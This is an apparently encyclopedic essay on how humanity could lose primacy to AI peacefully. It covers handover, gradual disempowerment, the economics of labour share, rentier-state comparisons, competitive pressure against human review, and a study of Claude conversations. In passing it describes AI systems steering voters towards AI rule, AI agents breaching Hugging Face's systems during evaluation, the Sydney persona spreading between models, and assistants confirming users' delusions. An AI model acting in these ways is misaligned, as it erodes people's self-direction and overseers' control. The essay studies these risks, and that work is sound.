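# Losing Human Primacy Without a War: Peaceful Handover to AI and Its Social and Psychological Costs

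## What human primacy is and how it could end without a fight

Human primacy is humans' current position as the most capable agents on Earth, with most of the power and the final say over the long-run future. Its possible end has become a practical subject because several companies are trying to build superintelligence, artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised concerns about humans losing this position in the early decades of computing.

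In most scenarios where humans lose primacy, an AI system with its own aims seizes control and people fail to stop it. But people could also lose primacy without being attacked, either because institutions gradually stop needing them or because people decide that AI should govern.

### The three parts of primacy

Capability, power and the final say can be separate, as some familiar cases show, but they have gone together for so long that it is easy to treat them as one thing.

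In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's program Deep Blue. Chess programs are now far stronger than any human player, but people still control the game. They write the rules, run the tournaments and decide whether programs may enter.

Having the final say matters only if the holder can use it. The British monarch has the final say on paper, because bills become law only with royal assent. But no monarch has refused assent since 1708, and one who tried it now would probably find that the authority was nominal.

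How well someone lives is poor evidence of who is in charge. Suppose a wealthy retiree's savings are run by a manager who invests far better than she does. She lives well and has made no financial decision in years. She still has the final say as long as she can read a statement and dismiss the manager by letter. If her mind fails, she loses the final say, though her income and comfort may stay exactly the same.

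Gorillas have lost all three. They are much stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide about parks, logging and poaching. Mountain gorillas have recovered since the 1980s because governments and conservation groups protect them. Writers on AI risk often suggest that superintelligent AI could put humans in the position gorillas are in now. The comparison is useful because it shows that a species can lose its place to another that mostly wishes it well. It is weaker as a forecast because, unlike gorillas, people are building the systems that could displace them and can still decide what to hand over.

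### Delegation, gradual disempowerment, handover and takeover

Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to influence the decisions that shape their society, whether or not they suffer in other ways. Four terms describe how control can pass to AI, and the first does not necessarily involve disempowerment.

- Delegation means letting an AI system decide or act while people keep a working ability to overrule it and take the task back.
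- Gradual disempowerment comes about through many small replacements of people by AI, with no seizure of power by anyone. The usual explanation is that institutions treat people well partly because they need them.
- A handover is a peaceful transfer to AI of the final say over important decisions. Some writers call it a "handoff", and it can be partial or complete. Critics use the label "handoverism" for the view that humanity will, or should, make such a transfer.
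- A takeover is the seizure of control by AI systems, or by people using them, against the will of those who held it.

If a small group used AI to capture a state, humans would still rule it, but nearly all of its inhabitants would have lost their influence. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A company can stop controlling its delivery routes and still control what it sells.

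The definitions are harder to apply to cases such as a benefits officer who approves every recommendation an AI system makes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who receive too many requests for verification may start approving them by habit, and that organisations may put experts into the chain merely to absorb the blame. The officer's case is still delegation, though badly supervised, if she could work through a file herself and the agency could run without the system. If neither is true, her approval is little more than a formality.

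Suppose next that companies replace their managers with AI one after another, because rivals that do so can charge less. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people losing control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. This is the plainest form of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose the final say without anyone seizing it or agreeing to give it up.

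A harder case to classify is a parliament that puts an AI system in charge of the national budget but keeps the right to repeal the arrangement by simple majority. At first this is delegation. Twenty years later the law is unchanged, but no official knows how to draw up a budget. This is probably best described as gradual disempowerment that began deliberately, because parliament chose to delegate the budget but no one decided when repeal would stop being practical. If parliament had also voted to give up its right to repeal, that would have been a handover.

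The last case is a referendum in which a majority votes to be governed by an AI system that has been their main source of news and advice for years. The philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) that one way to exercise power is to shape what other people want and believe. The vote was a takeover if the system steered opinion towards this result, and a handover if it advised people honestly. An observer might struggle to tell which, because the voters would sincerely want the outcome either way.

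### Whether AI's gain must be humanity's loss

Bales's main question, which comes before this sorting, is whether humans would lose their power if AI systems acquired a great deal of it. He thinks writers on takeover have worked hard on whether AI systems would gain power and rather neglected whether humans would lose theirs as a result.

Bales takes his definition of power from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Power is roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as money. Bales then distinguishes two meanings of the word. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do. A basketball coach has power over players who consent to the training, but does not disempower them. Bales calls illegitimate power-over domination, in which one party's gain is by definition another's loss. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of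 things, and one party's gain need not be another's loss. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich, and her patients also become able to do more than before.

The standard argument for expecting AI to seek power is that power, in the sense of power-to, is useful for almost any goal. Bales rejects the direct inference from "AI gains power" to "humans lose it" as invalid because the meaning of "power" changes between the two claims.

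Bales traces longer routes to three forms of disempowerment: domination; incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build a good daily life, with food, shelter and friendships; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation. Each route needs extra premises. Much depends on whether AI systems have goals of very wide scope. A system built to make as much money as possible, without limit of time or method, has some reason to seek control of everything, while one that must decide within a minute whether to make a single trade has almost none. If AI is to disempower people by controlling them, its abilities must also fall in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to control humans but weak enough to need their labour or be threatened by their interference. The argument is simplest if force also serves the AI better than trade.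 The Goldilocks condition does not apply to an AI that disempowers people by taking the resources they live on.

He argues that AI empowerment could disempower humans in several ways, but that the radical versions require extremely strong assumptions, and the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. He regards the matter as unsettled.

Bales wrote about takeover and assumed systems that seek power and do not care whether humans flourish. A handover might involve a system with neither trait. The system could be well aligned, meaning that it acts on the aims or interests of the people it is meant to serve. People might then never be incapacitated, and might be able to do far more than they can now. But the final say works like power-over, because if an AI system can overrule people on a question, people cannot also overrule the system on it. They can only divide the questions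 between them. So the inference that fails for power in general holds for the part of primacy that a handover gives away.

Bales imagines humanity keeping most of Earth's resources and running a flourishing society here, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way for their own civilisation. He classes this as disenfranchisement but accepts that some would not call it disempowerment. He leaves it partly open whether that term applies, because the choice of word depends on how bad one thinks the outcome is.

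People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They give the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so stays hungry after a great harvest. On their account, AI could reduce human control just by disrupting the things people rely on, and people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. The second possibility might appeal to a supporter of benevolent AI rule, but a population whose needs are all met by a ruler that chooses the goals has lost the ability to set them, which is half of the definition.

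### What would make the loss permanent

People have lost control of their governments many times and won it back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call disempowerment permanent only when humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic means of restoring it. They add that both conditions could hold while people remain alive and prosperous.

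For Sienicki and Sienicki, meaningful influence is people's practical ability, exercised through institutions, to shape the objectives that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. It does not require them to supervise every action or understand every machine. Neither dependence alone nor temporary delegation meets the paper's conditions for a loss of primacy.

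They keep the conditions apart with two quantities. $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$ runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how much effective influence people have at time $t$. $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is the probability that people avoid permanent loss, given some hazardous process $F$, so that

$$P(E_{\text{agency}} \mid F) = 1 - Q_{\text{agency}},$$

where $E_{\text{agency}}$ is the permanent loss of meaningful agency. Nobody has a calibrated scale for the first or a numerical estimate of the second, and the notation is shorthand. It does guard against a common slip. A country under a short AI-run emergency government could have very little influence today and excellent prospects of regaining it. Another country could still vote on everything while it closes the last places that train people to govern; its $H$ would be high and its $Q$ falling.

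The two conditions also call for different evidence. We can check, at least roughly, whether people have influence now by looking for decisions they have recently reversed, but permanence is a claim about the whole future. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that someone living just after a global dictatorship built with AI took power could not be certain that it would last. Such permanence is called lock-in, a state of affairs in which values or power arrangements can no longer realistically be changed.

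### A catastrophe in which nobody dies

Some writers put permanent disempowerment in the same class as human extinction. They rely on the definition of existential risk in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". His earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), drew a comparison with individual lives, grouping a life sentence in prison with death and severe brain injury as terminal outcomes. The prisoner may be healthy and well fed, but he has lost the chance of the life he hoped for.

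Of the four classes into which Bostrom divides existential risks, the natural home for a comfortable but powerless humanity is "flawed realization", where civilisation reaches the height of its technology in a form that is dismally and irreparably flawed. Such an outcome need not follow any disaster, which affects how one adds up the risk. If $E$ is an existential outcome and $C$ a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI, Sienicki and Sienicki write the total as

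$$P(E) = P(E \cap C) + P(E \cap C^{c}).$$

Gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe sits in the second term. An estimate built only from disasters silently sets that term to zero.

This depends on what counts as "desirable". Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and he sees no reason to equate what is worth valuing with the biological species. Greaves argues more explicitly that if AI replaced *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species, it need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors were intelligent and sentient. This is close to successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, although Greaves is defining a term and does not recommend the replacement.

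Calling a peaceful loss of control an existential catastrophe therefore requires adding a claim to the definition. One such claim is that human self-direction is itself a very large part of what makes a future good, so its permanent loss is ruinous even if everybody is happy. Another is that futures without human direction will probably turn out far worse by some other standard, such as welfare. People who rely only on the second claim should change their minds if someone convinces them that the AI would govern well, but that would give people who rely on the first no reason to change theirs. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their classification involves judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

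### Active and passive loss of control

Policy documents mostly speak of "loss of control". An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The previous edition, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), said "no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the newer wording and notes that an irrecoverable loss could lock in humanity's complete marginalisation indefinitely rather than cause extinction.

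The 2026 report keeps the distinction between active and passive loss of control, but in a footnote. Its section on loss of control covers only the active kind, in which AI systems undermine human control through their own behaviour. In the passive kind, people lose control because AI is in use almost everywhere and they depend on it too heavily to make decisions and keep society running. The report partly covers similar scenarios in its discussion of human autonomy. In the passive scenario described in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), competitive pressure and strong trust in AI lead people to delegate important decisions, which then become so complex or opaque that oversight is impractical.

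Gradual disempowerment is passive loss of control across a whole society. A handover fits that description less well, because people who knowingly give up the final say have not lost it through over-reliance. Newer official language leans further towards active loss of control. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, responded to a breach of the company Hugging Face's systems by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. It defines loss of control by whether people can still dependably steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. That test is sensible for a single system, but it could miss an economy in which every system's owner has a working off switch and can't afford to use it.

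## Why institutions might stop serving people they no longer need

Most people in rich countries can expect the government to run schools, employers to pay wages and shops to stock what they want. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain this partly by the fact that governments, firms and shops cannot run without people. They give this more weight than the usual explanation, that voters can dismiss governments and customers can go elsewhere. If AI ends institutions' dependence on people, they argue, institutions could stop treating people well, even if every AI system does what its owner tells it.

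Parts of the argument are older. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander discussed how groups of automated companies might form self-sufficient sectors of the economy. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a sudden loss of control was unlikely and warned instead of a "slow-rolling catastrophe", in which society gets ever better at pursuing what it can measure, such as reported crime, and loses its grip on what it wants, such as safety. Kulveit and his co-authors built a general argument out of such scenarios. It comes down to four premises:

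1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly every role, from factory work and management to art and companionship.
2. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them.
3. When the dependence ends, votes and consumer choice are too weak to replace it.
4. Losses in one domain speed up losses in the others.

They add that where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will probably pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

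### Explicit and implicit alignment

The paper applies the word "alignment" to institutions as well as AI systems. Explicit alignment comes from things people do on purpose to steer an institution, such as voting or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment comes from the institution's reliance on people's work and thought. For example, a mine owner who doesn't care about the miners might still open a clinic for them because sick miners can't dig coal. If the miners get parliament to require clinics, that is explicit alignment. If machines dug the coal instead, the owner would lose the original reason for running the clinic. The law would still require it, but the owner would now have a reason to get the law repealed.

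Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment may matter more than the explicit kind, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. The lack of such a society also makes the claim hard to test, and slavery is evidence against it. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved people and treated them terribly. This is also a strong counterexample to a remark by David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of the paper, who told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". His fuller claim is easier to defend. He argues that Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because freedom, private property and self-determination were the most effective recipe for growth. On this version, people are safe when the economy needs work that they do well only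 if they are educated and free.

Another difficulty for the argument is that rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners and on severely disabled people who will never work again. A defender can reply that pensioners vote, and that workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. But a defender who says this accepts that votes, family ties and self-interest across a lifetime already protect some people whose labour nobody needs. Institutions' dependence on people's labour looks like one protection among several, and the dispute is over how well the others would work without it.

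### What a general strike could stop

In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. People do most of the work and buy most of what is produced. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move into more complicated ones, but AI may take over those as well.

Duvenaud thinks the trouble of employing a person could exceed the value of the work. He accepts in principle economists' common objection that the number of jobs is not fixed, so people can always find something worth doing at some wage. But he points out that few firms would want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and adults may come to look equally unreliable beside machines. Rising wages would not show that the danger had passed. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages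 grow early in automation and then collapse before it is complete.

People could lose leverage over governments and employers even if their pay never fell. In a hypothetical economy, workers receive 60 of the 100 units of output produced each year, and owners of capital receive 40. AI then raises output to 1,000 while total wages stay at 60. Owners now receive 940, so anyone with a reasonable share of the capital may be far richer than before. But if wages roughly measure what workers contribute, a general strike that would once have stopped about 60% of output would now stop about 6%, and a government or an employer could outlast it. Wages would also provide only 6% of the revenue from a flat income tax, down from 60%.

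The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar position with a formal model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), which assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, wages settle at the cost of the computing that would replace the worker, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Output ends up as the sum of what computers and people contribute, so a walkout would reduce it by exactly the wage bill. That makes the example's 6% about right for the later economy. Its 60% is probably too low for the earlier one, because many machines today stand idle without someone to run them. Bargaining power would then fall more steeply than in the example.

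The result changes if some essential work resists automation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its name from the observation that physical skills which come easily to people are often hard to give to machines. It writes output as

$$Y = A\,X_c^{1-\beta}X_p^{\beta},$$

where $X_c$ is cognitive work, $X_p$ is physical work and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. If at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate with any amount of computing, labour's share of income tends to $\beta$ however much cognitive work the machines do. With $\beta = 0.3$, people would keep 30%. They would also have enormous leverage, since output falls to zero if nobody does the physical work. But the result requires that the task stay out of reach permanently. If robots can do it at some finite cost, a large enough economy will eventually pay that cost.

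Wages could also fall in absolute terms. In the benchmark model of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), the tasks that only people can do shrink at a rate $\rho_\beta$. AI makes people more productive at the remaining tasks, which adds $\theta\rho_a$ to the growth of labour income, and the rest of the productive environment adds $\rho_h$. Labour income collapses if $\rho_\beta$ persistently exceeds $\theta\rho_a + \rho_h$. The steady 60 in the example is therefore a middling case, and Restrepo's model, in which wages stay positive, is among the more favourable ones.

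### Work that customers want a person to do

Part of what a concert-goer pays for is a human being on the stage. If enough demand is like this, people might keep their place in the economy after machines can do everything else. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, shows that even a mild taste for human work could be enough. Let $K$ be the goods that machines make per person and $L$ the goods that only people can provide, and let satisfaction be

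$$u(K,L) = 10(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L}).$$

Machine goods can give up to ten units of satisfaction and human work at most one. But the supply of human work is limited, while machine goods become so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing. If prices follow the value of the last unit and the amount of human work, $L$, stays at 1, people spend about 12% of their income on human work when the amount of machine goods, $K$, is 2, about 52% when $K$ is 5 and about 99% when $K$ is 10.

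The essay nevertheless concludes that labour's share will probably approach zero. Human work would have to compete for spending with other things that stay scarce, such as land and natural beaches. Armies and litigants spend to outdo their rivals, so abundance does not satisfy them. Some people would pay almost any amount for extra years of life. Human performances also take time, and someone with a far better way to spend the evening may turn down a free ticket. Arts, entertainment and recreation now account for 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in that sector for less than 0.6%.

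Suppose the essay is too pessimistic and most income does go to performers, chefs and priests. People would then have good incomes and pay a large share of taxes. But they would still have much less leverage than miners or railway workers had a century ago, because the power stations and the army would keep running if performers went on strike.

### Living on property

Humanity could perhaps live without working, as pensioners do, on shares, land and savings that the law protects. Guive Assadi, who works for the AI company Mechanize, gives an unusually strong version of this reply in AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He imagines a world in which AI systems own property and people do no useful work.

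He asks why the other 49 American states do not seize everything in Alaska, which he values at roughly a trillion dollars. They have the votes to change the constitution and would win a war. He answers that everyone else would see they might be next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. When the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories after 1917, he says, industrial output fell by 80%.

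The interviewer, Daniel Filan, replies that Alaskans produce things and closely resemble the people who would be robbing them, whereas AI systems could distinguish between those who contribute something and those who contribute nothing. Assadi thinks that distinction would frighten the AI systems too, because today's best model will one day be obsolete, perhaps with savings, and a rule that lets others take from those who contribute nothing would then apply to it. Filan then suggests that AI systems may be easier to upgrade than people, in which case they would have less to fear.

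The protection therefore depends on AI continuing to progress and on AI systems expecting newer ones to surpass them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, also wants AI systems to have an interest in existing law, because he thinks people will be "totally outcompeted". Humanity's whole stake in the future would then depend on laws, contracts and property rights surviving.

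Those who doubt that property and political connections would protect people often cite the English aristocracy, which had both before the Industrial Revolution yet lost power to entrepreneurs. Duvenaud cites this example too, but admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small permanent income. He expects a long comfortable period, followed by trouble when land or energy becomes scarce again. Property taxes already push some elderly owners out of large houses, and a machine economy could put the same pressure on people who occupy land that it could use more productively.

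The aristocrats lost power, but many of their descendants are still rich. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people keep their wealth or even grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. Secure property is a good protection against absolute disempowerment, but it does little to preserve people's influence over the economy. Human pensioners can also rely on judges, police officers and tax officials who are people like them. A large part of the world's population owns very little, so retirement for them would mean living on whatever the state chose to redistribute.

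### A state that can manage without its citizens

States need people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and write and apply the law. Each of these roles gives the population some power over its rulers. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to want educated, productive citizens. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse an order or side with a crowd.

AI could loosen all three at once. Duvenaud describes what happens now if someone announces on the radio that he is the new president. People call soldiers they know to find out whether it is true, and the plotter still has to persuade many commanders. If the army consisted of robots, a few people with administrator access would not have to persuade anyone.

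*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a corporate form for AI agents, responds to the worry about gradual disempowerment partly by arguing that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that elections may continue, but they expect politicians to depend increasingly on AI systems to tell them what the law is, draft new laws and put them into effect, until reviewing any decision also requires AI. People could then still vote, but the officials they elected would be unable to replace the AI systems.

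Duvenaud also expects the state's attitude toward its citizens to change. People living on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would have plenty of free time, and their main way to get richer would be to demand a larger payment for their group. Governments might come to see them as a source of unrest and restrict protest. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, saw a tension between the claim that citizens would lose political power and the claim that they would be such effective activists that the state would have to suppress them. Duvenaud replied that their effectiveness would provoke the crackdown, and that a government no longer needs to let people move about freely if they have no work to go to.

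His reply explains why a government might want to restrict its citizens, but doesn't fully explain how an elected government would get away with it while those citizens are most of the electorate. Constitutional limits would not disappear as soon as the government's incentives changed. States that already depend less on their citizens than most do can help show how much those incentives matter.

### The comparison with oil states

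A rentier state lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and has little need to tax its population. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states as evidence that governments grow more independent of their citizens when they need those citizens less. Rulers can pay off the army and the elite, and people who pay no tax are less inclined to demand a say in government.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, makes the comparison carelessly. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are well off by world standards but have little power over their rulers. Their actual situation fits the theory better, since the worry is about people who are comfortable but have no influence.

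The statistical evidence is respectable but contested. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), a review of the research, found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable and increases some kinds of corruption. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2008) followed individual countries over time instead of comparing countries with one another, and found no evidence that dependence on oil or minerals undermines democracy. Andersen and Ross (2014) reexamined Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that oil may not have hindered democracy before the 1970s but has had a pronounced effect since about 1980. They argue that foreign companies used to take most of the profits, and that oil began to obstruct democracy once governments in developing countries captured the money.

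If that explanation is right, it matters a great deal who collects the income from AI. A dictator who controls the data centres would be in much the same position as one who controls the oil wells. A government would not be in that position if the AI profits went to thousands of private shareholders or to companies abroad, though it might answer to someone other than its citizens.

Norway is the standard counterexample. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse*, which compares AI with oil wealth, even includes it among its rentier states. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund under parliamentary control. Botswana is perhaps more impressive because its institutions were so young. It became independent in 1966 and discovered large diamond deposits a year later. It has held regular elections ever since, and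 its ruling party lost office peacefully in 2024.

These cases suggest that democracies can survive a windfall, and the findings about oil are mostly that dictatorships last longer, not that established democracies collapse. But both countries still need their people. Norwegians staff the army, the hospitals and most of the economy, and pay a great deal of tax. Saudi Arabia also needs soldiers and clerks, many of them citizens. Oil states show what can happen when a state needs its people's taxes less, but there is no example of a state that needs none of its people's taxes, labour or military service. The comparison therefore supports the direction of the argument but leaves the size of the effect unknown.

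### Culture with other carriers

Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that beliefs, customs and works of art compete to spread, and that until now they could spread only through people. A useful recipe helps the community that adopts it, and a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. This has never kept out every harmful idea, but it has limited how much damage one could do. They think the limit would weaken once AI systems write, select and pass on much of culture, because an idea could then spread among machines while it harmed people.

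An early example of behaviour passing from one model to another through published text is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, would slip into a similar character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating.

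A milder outcome would resemble the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, yet these cultures have little influence over the states around them. Human culture might similarly flourish inside a civilisation that mostly ignored it.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point of the process, because it is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. But wages could fall without values changing first. The paper also claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, though researchers still dispute how large those effects are. Of the three domains, culture has the least evidence behind it. Wiblin called it the most original part of the argument and perhaps the hardest to understand.

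### Whether people would notice and stop it

The paper argues that influence between domains can do harm as easily as it can correct problems. Voters can regulate companies, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape law and public attitudes. A remedy in one domain can also move the weakness to another. If the state replaces lost wages with a basic income, people can still eat, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them.

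The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas societies also resist. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and provoke counter-movements, so he finds it implausible that they would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause major conflict, possibly before the technology itself does. This is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth, but it offers limited comfort, because Jedlička predicts upheaval and reversals without claiming that people will end up with more control.

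AI itself could strengthen the resistance. If everyone has an obedient and capable assistant, it can warn its user that she is losing influence and tell her how to vote or organise. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* compares such a system to prosthetic legs, which extend what their user can do, rather than a sedan chair, in which others carry her. Several readers in the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argued that people do not want to be powerless, so AI that really served each of them would help them avoid it.

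Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons why it may fail. First, good advice does not solve a coordination problem. Makers of clickbait know what they are producing, and many viewers regret watching it, but a creator who switches to long educational films loses the audience to someone else. Second, governments may refuse to let the public have fully loyal AI. They already have good reasons to stop AI from helping with bombs, and could extend the ban to help with organising an effective protest, which would leave citizens with what he calls "hobbled civilian versions".

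People might also ignore their AI assistants' advice. One LessWrong commenter, borrowing an argument from Christiano, treats this as a one-time loss. If only 1% of people listened, human control of the future might fall to a hundredth of what it could have been, but that 1% would keep their share from then on. This is less reassuring the more one cares about the other 99%. Still, the objection that loyal assistants could protect people's interests is probably the most serious one to the argument as a whole, because it relies on the same capabilities that are supposed to cause the problem. It is strongest if loyal AI reaches the public early, while voters can still insist on keeping it.

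### How far opinion is divided

*Gradual disempowerment*, 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem for people choosing careers, reports disagreement over how serious the problem is and how it relates to other worries about alignment. The organisation says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are. It lists several reasons to give the problem less priority: advanced AI may help to solve it, a catastrophe may be very unlikely unless AI systems actively scheme, there may be no good solutions, and the outcome might not be a catastrophe at all.

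People also disagree about who would end up with the power. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic accepted that AI could concentrate power dangerously but expected it to concentrate in human hands. He argued that companies mostly act in their shareholders' interests today, and he could not see how shareholders would lose the ability to spend their profits as they liked. One of the paper's authors replied that the first barrier to fall would likely be the denial of legal rights to AI systems. The dispute matters less to someone who owns no shares, since she would lose her influence in either case.

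Numerical estimates depend on the outcome people have in mind. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 50% chance in 2024 that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. He defines doom as the loss of almost everything he values, even if some people survive, and his figure includes faster routes than gradual disempowerment. He thinks the most likely future begins with gradual disempowerment and ends in a coup or an AI takeover.

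This estimate is one person's judgement, and Duvenaud describes himself as an amateur in the social sciences it depends on. It also depends largely on his values. He said it would fall to between 5% and 10% if he were content with whatever kind of life competition produced.

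## Why people might give up control willingly, and whether they could take it back

A company may let AI run its operations just to keep up with a competitor, without wanting people to lose control. People also delegate because a system does the job better than they do, or because asking it is pleasant and saves effort. At first, anyone who delegates for these ordinary reasons can still change course.

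### The price of human review

In an example with made-up numbers, two rival companies start at the same size. One gives AI full control of its operations and grows 20% a year. The other has people review the AI's important decisions, which slows its growth to 15%. Hardly anyone would notice the difference after a year, but after 20 years the first company would be $(1.20/1.15)^{20} \approx 2.3$ times as large as the second and do about 70% of their combined business. The second company's investors would probably have asked long before then why it pays for review.

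So far the example includes only the cost of review. Suppose full delegation also brings a yearly risk of a disaster that destroys the company, and review removes this risk. If the risk is about 4.2% a year, the two policies do equally well on average. But after 20 years about 57% of the companies that delegated everything would have failed, and each survivor would be 2.3 times as large as a company that kept its reviewers. Anyone who studied only the market leaders would conclude that review was a waste of money. Companies have even less reason to pay for review if the disaster would mostly hurt other people.

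The pressure depends heavily on how much review slows growth. If better tools cut the slowdown from five percentage points to one, so that the rivals grew at 20% and 19% a year, the faster one would be only about 18% larger after 20 years.

AI developers describe their own position in similar terms. When Anthropic loosened its safety policy in 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told reporters that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's stock-market filing to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop" by having its models take over the work of improving themselves. A company that wants to go faster has an interest in saying that it has no choice, but outsiders expect the same behaviour. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026),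 in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts, expect competition to make developers automate as fast as they can even if they dislike the effects.

People may also hand over control without pressure from rivals, because an AI system makes fewer mistakes than they do. Suppose a system misreads 20 medical scans in 1,000 and a radiologist misreads 50. If she overrules the system whenever she disagrees with it, the hospital ends up with her error rate, and 30 more patients get a wrong reading. Her review helps only if she can tell when she is likely to be right and the system wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) mentions the remark in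 its account of a later post, in which he wrote that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. The two statements are compatible if people can keep self-determination while giving up many individual decisions, which depends partly on whether they can take those decisions back.

### People who hand their decisions to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how individuals give up judgement to AI. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

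The study is about situational disempowerment, the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions go against her values. The researchers could seldom tell a person's values from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these results. They rated this potential as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot, or a user left many decisions in different areas of life to Claude.

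One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one step of a human's. That is a lenient standard on such a short scale, and the paper warns against treating the rates as precise.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could seriously distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common when people talked about their own lives:

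| Topic | Conversations with moderate or severe potential |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Society and culture | about 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| Software development | below 1% |

Software development made up about 40% of all use, which keeps the overall rate low.

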